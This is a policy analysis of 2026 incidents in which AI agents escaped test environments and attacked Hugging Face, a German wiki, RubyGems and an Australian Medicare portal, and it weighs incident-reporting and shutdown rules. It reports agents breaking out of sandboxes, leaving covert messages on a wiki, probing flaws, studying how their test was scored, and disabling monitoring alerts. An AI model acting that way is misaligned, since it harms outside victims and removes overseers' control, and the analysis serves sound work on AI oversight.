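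| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers | – | By 7 September (disputed) | Early September | – |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Outside researchers | – | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September | – |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI, about August | September | September | September | – |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Found it itself | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Attack over before OpenAI traced it; OpenAI contained the agents from 20 July |

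### A prompt report, a week too late

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents in the test got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents first got out. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July, which fits the two and a half days that California's lawyers give. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

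METR, which tests frontier models, investigated with OpenAI's consent. It concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored, whereas early accounts said they had been looking for the answers. METR counted about 700 of some 1,200 agents as participants.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, moved to contain them, and disclosed this publicly the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company did not learn it had lost control of its agents until after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

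OpenAI informed the European Commission quickly. On 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before going public, The Indian Express reported. If so, the Commission received OpenAI's notice on 20 or 21 July, within about a day of the company identifying its agents. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

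But the attack had ended a week earlier. A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed. The weak step was detection, the first of the eight steps between an event and the end of the harm.

### Two incidents that outsiders uncovered

DseWiki is a public German-language website that programmers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results, links and hints there for later agents to find. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. That is an average of about 280 edits a day. The researchers also found that some agents had tried to get round their own restrictions or probed the site for security flaws.

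Reuters reported the story in early September. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about it, but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's confirmation deserves more weight because he spoke for the body that receives the reports. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI had not reported the incident before the press covered it. In any case, the agents' activity on the wiki had stopped 67 days before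 Regnier spoke.

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software. On 11 September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

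OpenAI may have had nothing serious to report if its account is right, but it probably had more to explain if the researchers are right. OpenAI's logs are the best evidence, but under the reporting duty, OpenAI is the first to judge what they show. An authority that waits for a formal report will therefore miss the cases that OpenAI wrongly decides not to report.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it had reported the more severe breach at Hugging Face. Takáts's model instead predicts that the EU's large fines would push a company to report doubtful cases too, but the Commission had been able to impose such fines for less than seven weeks. A report can also lead to an investigation, which is a much larger burden than the paperwork, and Innes's model predicts that a company facing burdensome consequences needs a stronger incentive to come forward.

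### Medicare, Claude and Gemini

In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The government was both the victim and an authority that could respond, so one message to the right office would have notified the victim and alerted the authority. An email to a general inbox works only if whoever opens it recognises its importance and knows where to send it, and the FBI's handling of the Nassar allegations shows how easily that can fail.

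OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The victim cannot check its own systems or close the gap that let the agent in until it knows about the intrusion. A company has some reason to wait, because an early account may be wrong and may alarm people needlessly, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning on the first day and still finished its investigation.

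It is unclear how much harm the breach did. Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. California's complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information", but that passage does not name the Medicare portal.

Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently prompted by the news about Hugging Face, and found three in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a configuration error at Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models, had given Claude a live internet connection in what should have been a simulated environment. Anthropic told the Commission about the three incidents before announcing them on 30 July. Reuters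 reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth.

Three cases in 140,000 is about one run in 47,000. An inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any, so spot checks are a poor way to look for events this rare. The review shows that a developer can find them afterwards if it examines every run, but Anthropic had not found the first one in the roughly three months before it looked.

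The consequences of a breach can outlast the run that caused it. In one of the three incidents, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Stopping the agent does not remove such a package from other people's computers. The owners have to know about the package before they can remove it, so notifying them can limit harm even long after the agent has stopped.

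Google was slower to tell the public. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena doubted that American state laws required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta wrote that none of the breakouts by late November had clearly met the states' definition.

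Lawyers disagree about two questions under the EU's AI Act. The first is whether the harm was serious enough to report. Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died or was injured, and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

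It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. According to Hardwareluxx, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the July test. A Commission official responded that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it did in the Hugging Face case. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

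The official's answer fits the purpose of the law better, because the exemption is hard to justify once a test has reached systems outside the company. But it makes the duty to report depend on an escape's effects rather than the escape itself. California's complaint describes swarms of OpenAI's agents compromising the company's internal infrastructure and obtaining administrator-level access to critical systems. If those agents affected nothing outside OpenAI, the official's reading would probably not require a report, and neither would the state laws unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Yet an official trying to prevent the next outside attack would want to hear about that incident first.

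OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Commission despite the legal dispute. The dispute matters more for borderline cases such as RubyGems, where the company would have to volunteer a report it may not think is required.

### The Commission asks questions

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Other accounts give 29 August. The Commission said on 1 September that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These could be valuable, since outsiders uncovered two of the five incidents in the table.

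Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and was investigating both companies. Constantin relayed this report but noted that her outlet had not verified it.

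The Commission later asked about particular incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. It had learned of some cases from the press.

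The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who said the questions about the breaches dated from October. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

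By Virkkunen's dates, the Commission asked OpenAI specific questions about the Hugging Face breach 108 days after the company's public account of it. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The AI Office had reasons to be slower. It had only just gained its powers, faced a dispute over whether the law applied, and had no permit to suspend. The case was also less urgent because OpenAI had already contained the agents. But the Office could have asked OpenAI how many other incidents there had been without first resolving the legal dispute, and an answer in August might have revealed the wiki and RubyGems incidents before outside researchers did.

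### The American investigations and California's lawsuit

On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it, though the agency may have widened its questions afterwards.

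California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with known weaknesses. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

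Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of the four OpenAI incidents in the table counts as one loss of control, they make up less than 5% of that total. The count is little evidence of how serious the others were. Some may have lasted seconds and had no effect outside the company, and the count may omit losses of control that nobody noticed.

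According to the complaint, OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. His published statement neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

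Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on a duty to report AI incidents. He could investigate because the attack was public knowledge, and he subpoenaed what OpenAI had not volunteered. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, has no subpoena power. If the court grants an injunction that limits OpenAI's testing, that may be the first official intervention to result from any of these incidents. The suit came 126 days after the attack ended, and a contested case could take years.

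Criminal law offers less. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear whose intention would count when an AI system acts on its own.

### The developers stop some of their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their research before any authority told them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments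 for several weeks.

OpenAI went further after another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, testing and other uses of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

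These pauses count as interventions because they stopped activity that might have caused further incidents. Official pressure may have contributed, because the Commission had been in contact with both companies since July. But OpenAI announced its first pause six days before the earliest date given for the AI Office's formal requests. Embarrassment, the risk of lawsuits and alarm among staff are at least equally plausible causes.

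The September incident is the clearest case of someone noticing an agent misbehaving and stopping it. OpenAI was best placed to do this because it could stop a training run immediately, without proving anything to anyone. An official would first have had to learn of the run, then persuade OpenAI to stop it or find a legal basis for an order.

However, a developer's ability to act quickly is useful only if it detects the problem. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control models under test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

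The developer also decides when to resume, usually without an outsider checking the repair. Waymo returned to the freeways in July with software that had not fixed the fault. A company that loses customers and falls further behind competitors every week it stays paused has a strong motive to conclude that its new safeguards are good enough.

### What a report to an authority achieved

There is no evidence that a report to an authority ended the activity in any of the five cases. Authorities received notice of four of them, counting the disputed report about the wiki and OpenAI's email to the Australian government, and none of these notices is known to have led to an official intervention by early December. Four is a very small number to generalise from. If authorities intervened after half of all such reports, four in a row would still lead to no intervention about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).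 The four cases are also not independent, because three involved the same company and two were reported to the same office in the same fortnight.

The low rate also reflects timing. The July reports reached officials too late to stop the attacks, and the wiki activity had ended before the Commission could enforce anything. A count limited to reports that arrived while agents were still active might include no cases.

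Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI about the attack, which no law required, comes closest to a counter-example. After receiving it, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and contained them. The warning worked because it went to the company that could switch the agents off. It would have been less useful if Hugging Face had known only that some AI agent was responsible and had reported this to a government office that could not identify the agent's owner.

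Publication also helped, because the news about Hugging Face apparently led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found breaches that had gone unnoticed since April and then suspended some of its testing. A confidential report to the AI Office would not have prompted that search unless the Office had passed on a warning. In these cases the public announcement did part of what legislators expect the overseeing body to do.

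The strongest argument for mandatory reporting is that an earlier report might have prevented a later incident. Although each episode ended, OpenAI kept testing agents that could escape their test environments, so by the definition used here the harm was ongoing from May. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days after the activity on the German wiki stopped. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the agents on the wiki in May, an official would have had about seven weeks before that attack to ask whether the test environments were secure.

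The official probably could not have done more than ask. The AI Office had no enforcement powers before August, and California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to change its tests. After 2 August the AI Office had both the reports and enforcement powers, but the September incident still happened seven weeks later. The AI Office could reasonably have wanted to give OpenAI's August safeguards time to work, and the September incident was minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office's strongest power, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, would not have stopped a training run inside OpenAI.

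## Design features that link reports to intervention

### A stop that does not wait for an official

Some industries set in advance the conditions under which an operation must stop, and require the operator to stop it without waiting for an official to learn of the danger and decide. The authority learns of the stop after it has begun.

An American nuclear plant's operating licence lists the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs, and how long the operator may continue without each item. If one of two duplicate emergency cooling systems fails, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operator must shut the reactor down, and must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, within four hours of starting the shutdown. Nobody at the NRC has to judge whether the fault is dangerous, because engineers settled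 that question in advance. These limits occasionally force a needless shutdown. The NRC can agree not to enforce a limit for a short time if shutting down would be riskier than continuing.

These limits work only for conditions that somebody detects. The licence of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio forbade any leak through the wall of the reactor's cooling system, but the reactor kept running with a leak because nobody had identified it. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the plant and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

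Doctors who test new cancer drugs often follow a stopping rule. They give three patients a dose, and raise it for the next three if nobody has a severe reaction. If one patient has a severe reaction, they give the same dose to three more and raise it only if none of those three does. They stop raising the dose after two severe reactions. When a dose severely harms half of all patients, this rule prevents a further increase 83% of the time. It also prevents an increase 9% of the time when the dose severely harms only one patient in ten, so it sometimes holds back a useful drug.

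In larger trials, an independent committee checks the results at intervals. In 1989, one such committee halted the use of two heart-rhythm drugs in an American trial. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Because patients were randomly assigned to the drugs or the placebo, this is unusually good evidence that stopping the drugs prevented deaths.

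A stopping rule fails if harm spreads faster than anyone can observe it. In 2006 doctors in London gave a new antibody drug to six volunteers about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first man reacted, and all six became critically ill. Hundreds of AI agents working at once pose the same problem, so a stopping rule for them would have to operate automatically, for example by ending a test as soon as an agent reaches a system outside the test.

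British money-laundering law pauses suspicious payments. A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and risks prosecution if it pays first. The agency has seven working days to refuse, after which the bank may pay if it has heard nothing. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait up to 31 more days, which a court can extend, while investigators decide whether to seize the money. The American banks in the FinCEN Files did not have to hold payments in this way.

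The agency received about 62,000 such requests in the year to March 2020 and refused only a small share, so most of the payments it delayed went ahead. Delay can be expensive for an innocent customer. One businessman sued HSBC, claiming that its delays to four transfers had cost him more than $300 million, and lost in 2012.

### Power to order a stop, with a court to check it

Limits written in advance cannot cover a danger that nobody foresaw. American workplace law deals with such dangers in two ways. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the area immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterwards before an independent commission. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can only ask the employer to stop and, if the employer refuses, recommend that the Labor Department seek a court order.

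The mine inspector's power is clearly quicker, but quick orders did not prevent the explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. Inspectors had issued 48 withdrawal orders there in 2009 under a related power that covers serious repeated violations. Each order applied to the affected part of the mine and ended once the operator had corrected the violation. A regulator that can stop only one fault at a time may never deal with the management that keeps causing faults.

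Court review can let a company overturn a safety notice without preventing inspectors from acting on incomplete evidence. In 2013, British safety inspectors barred the use of stairways to the helicopter deck on a Chevron platform in the North Sea because the metal looked dangerously corroded. Chevron had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal could take the later tests into account and cancel the inspectors' notice. Under British law, an appeal does not normally suspend such a notice, so the company bears the loss until the appeal is decided. This is an argument for hearing appeals within days.

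### A duty to reply by a fixed date

Controllers wanted to move the Potomac helicopter route in 2013, but there is no record of an official answer. NTSB recommendations are harder to overlook because federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply to each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will carry it out and, if not, why. This requirement takes little effort to meet and makes neglect easy to see.

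A recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not compel the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to act. In 1996 a fuel tank explosion destroyed a TWA airliner off New York and killed 230 people. That December the NTSB recommended that the FAA stop airliners from flying with explosive vapour in their tanks. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring a remedy until 2008.

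Coroners in England and Wales have a similar tool. A coroner whose inquest reveals a risk of further deaths must report it to somebody who could reduce the risk. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing, but faces no penalty for failing to reply. Researchers at King's College London studied coroners' reports on maternal deaths from 2013 to 2023 and found published replies to fewer than half, though some recipients may have sent replies that were not published. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that had not replied.

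A deadline is stronger if the rules specify what happens when the authority does not reply. Under the British money-laundering rule, the payment can go ahead if officials do not reply in time, which protects customers from delays. The opposite default, keeping an activity suspended until the authority replies, would protect the public better while the authority was busy, but an overloaded office could then close a harmless business by failing to respond.

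### A short notice first, the full account later

Speed and completeness conflict if the law requires only one report. Wei and Heim suggest that severe AI incidents may call for a phased reporting duty, in which the company gives notice soon after discovery and adds its findings later. Early notice lets officials judge whether they need to respond, and the company still has time to investigate.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes rules for prompt incident reporting in other American industries. Nuclear operators must notify the NRC within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and then keep it informed of how well their protective measures are working. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically modified organism escapes containment. Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately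 and report what they know about the damage and the aircraft's position.

Ortega cites these as precedents but offers no comparison showing that fast notice reduced harm. He notes that Pennsylvania's governor did not announce a partial evacuation until about 56 hours after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a nuclear reactor partly melted down.

The main drawback of early reporting is that first accounts are often wrong. Nuclear operators can formally withdraw a notice if the event turns out not to qualify, which makes it less risky to report early. A law could likewise excuse honest mistakes in the first notice while punishing a company that knowingly leaves something out, as Cruise did.

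### Near misses

Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At that ratio, an office that receives ten reports of harm a year would also receive 3,000 reports of near misses, and could overlook the serious cases.

The nuclear industry keeps the number of reports manageable by listing the specific safeguards whose failure an operator must report. Ortega writes that in 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a structure meant to contain escaping radiation had not worked for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming. NRC analysts then rank the more serious events by estimating the probability that each would damage the reactor core, given what had already failed. They call an event a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor,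 as Davis-Besse was, if it was at least one in a thousand.

Nobody has an equally developed model of how an AI incident becomes a disaster, so an AI office could not calculate such probabilities with any confidence. It could still use a list of events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, disabling its monitoring or copying model weights. Each of these defeats a particular safeguard, and a company can report it without first working out what it implies about catastrophic risk. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment, since no harm occurred. That consensus may be harder to maintain if a company reports the same near miss every month without fixing the cause.

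### Reports from victims, staff and outsiders

Mandatory reporting fails if the company has not noticed the event or prefers not to report it, but other people may know about it. The FAA hears of an estimated 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife, according to a study that Wei and Heim summarise. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

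The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Separate programmes can suit each group, but a member of the public may not know which one to use. The American government's National Response Center instead accepts reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and forwards each to the right agency, so callers do not need to know which agency is responsible.

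California's online reporting portal is the beginning of such a channel for AI. Outsiders' reports are less likely to reflect a company's interests, but they are less complete. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could count the edits but not see the agents' instructions. An outside report is therefore most useful to an authority that can demand the company's logs. However, staff will spend time on complaints that lead nowhere, and perhaps on some malicious ones from competitors.

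### Experts with access, and reports in one place

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. Ortega also describes a federal programme whose inspectors can make unannounced visits and examine records at laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Inspectors like these can look at the equipment instead of relying on the company's description of it.

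Inspectors still have to recognise how serious a problem is. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about acid deposits but did not realise how serious they were. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions, so the NRC limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. Anyone able to inspect a frontier AI developer could probably earn much more by working for one, so salaries would be a large part of the cost.

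Even an expert needs to see enough cases to spot a shared cause. In the United States, 22 agencies administer at least 45 separate requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, and Wei and Heim point out that this fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all attacked outside organisations during tests. An office that held reports from all three companies could have checked whether the test environments shared a weakness. But it would also hold a list of security flaws at the leading AI companies, which would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

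### Protection, secrecy and publicity

To encourage candour, the Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from its reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

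Copying these protections does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar confidential system for railways and asked NASA to run that one too. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry from the start.

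Secrecy can also hinder intervention. Investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. If officials keep a report confidential, potential victims cannot use it to protect themselves, and it cannot prompt other companies to search their own records, as Anthropic apparently did after the news about Hugging Face. But publication can make companies more guarded, and some keep fewer records when they expect those records to be used in court. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed also helps attackers.

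A law can reduce the conflict by treating the reporter, the report and the hazard differently. It could keep an employee's name secret, and bar prosecutors from using a prompt notice against the company while still letting them use the company's logs. The authority could warn those at risk immediately and publish technical details after the repair. The law should not protect a company for continuing the activity it reported. If a report gave that immunity, a company could file one and carry on, much as the banks in the FinCEN Files did.

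### What the academic proposals would do

Wei and Heim drew their suggestions from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted reporting systems by seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what the recipient does next, but did not recommend a single design. They suggest that a government that wants both candour and accountability may need several systems, with a non-regulator collecting voluntary reports and a regulator receiving compulsory ones.

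The comparison shows what is possible but provides little evidence about what works best. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so they could not compare them with industries where reporting had failed, and they did not measure whether any feature reduced harm. They acknowledge that they have not weighed the costs against the benefits, and that other policies might achieve the same goals better. They also doubt that the aviation model suits AI, where companies compete fiercely, share little data and have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme. A close relationship between regulator and industry, which helped in aviation, might give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

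Ortega proposes a more specific scheme, limited to threats to national security. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have 24 hours to report it, and a government agency would coordinate the emergency response. Afterwards the agency could examine the model and the developer's records, then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

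He illustrates this with an invented attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that a criminal has used its model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed in its security case that the model's safeguards would resist such manipulation, so the event is an incident. It blocks the criminal's access and then, six hours after the discovery, phones the agency, which warns the grid's operator. Investigators begin a detailed inquiry 20 days later and eventually make all developers test for the same weakness. It seems sensible for the developer to stop the misuse of its own model while the agency protects the victim and extends the fix to other developers.

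A weakness of the definition, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it is harder to say what evidence would weaken a broad claim, and he does not set a standard for this. If every successful trick against a chatbot counted, the agency would receive far too many reports. He also does not address whether a government agency would have the technical capacity for these investigations.

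The regime is also limited to models already available to the public, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write security cases for internal use. If one had claimed that "agents in this test cannot reach the internet", the first edit to the German wiki would have counted as an incident, even if no one was hurt.

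### California's recommendations of November 2026

California's proposals go further than its current law in almost every respect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build in a way to shut down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the summer's attacks he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea and to find a way to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

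It recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more types of incident, CalMatters reported. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would set safety standards, and licensed outside organisations would test developers against them. Companies would also have to show that they could shut their models down. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, their shutdown plans would include halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access in cooperation with cloud providers, and independent specialists would test the plans regularly.

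Under a California proposal, the state could order a company to stop if it could not or would not contain a dangerous model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

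This combines several of the features above, including advance planning by the company, a power to order a stop, court review and a duty to learn from each order. No state has tried the combination on AI. The report accepts the most serious practical objection, which is that officials may be unable to disable a model already running on independent servers, as Al Bayan notes. An order to the developer would do little if somebody else held the weights, and testing the shutdown plan would help only while the developer still controlled the model.

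The outside testers might not be independent enough. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reported. The report suggests the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure. The state could also revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or expertise.

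A mistaken shutdown could do serious harm, since hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model. The rule that officials choose the least restrictive measure reduces this risk, but they would have to know the company's systems well enough to identify that measure quickly. The report also proposes that the state hold a reserve power to cap the use of AI in developing more powerful AI. AI Special Session's *Newsom* argues that this is too cautious and calls for the cap to start now, for fear that the government will recognise the danger too late.

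None of this is law. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order cannot create the shutdown power, which requires legislation. The new legislature is due to meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January. A legislative expert interviewed for KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) therefore expected lawmakers to take up AI regulation in January. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January, has promised to seek "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

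### What a shorter deadline would have changed in July

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a 48-hour deadline could achieve. Let L be the time before the developer discovers what its agents are doing, N the time it then takes to notify the authority, A the time the authority needs to act, and T the time the activity would otherwise last. The authority can interrupt the activity only if

L + N + A < T

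For the July attack, L was nine days (11 to 20 July) and T was about two and a half days, so even an instant report and an instant order would have come too late.

If the attack had been reportable and the deadline had run from discovery, as it does under SB 53, OpenAI could have given notice as late as the following dates.

| Deadline after discovery on 20 July | Latest date for notice | Days after the attack ended | Days before the incident of 20 September |
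|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 22 July | 9 | 60 |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 10 | 59 |
| 15 days | 4 August | 22 | 47 |

OpenAI told the European Commission by 21 July, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required. It may not have had to tell California at all, and a shorter deadline would not change that, because deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

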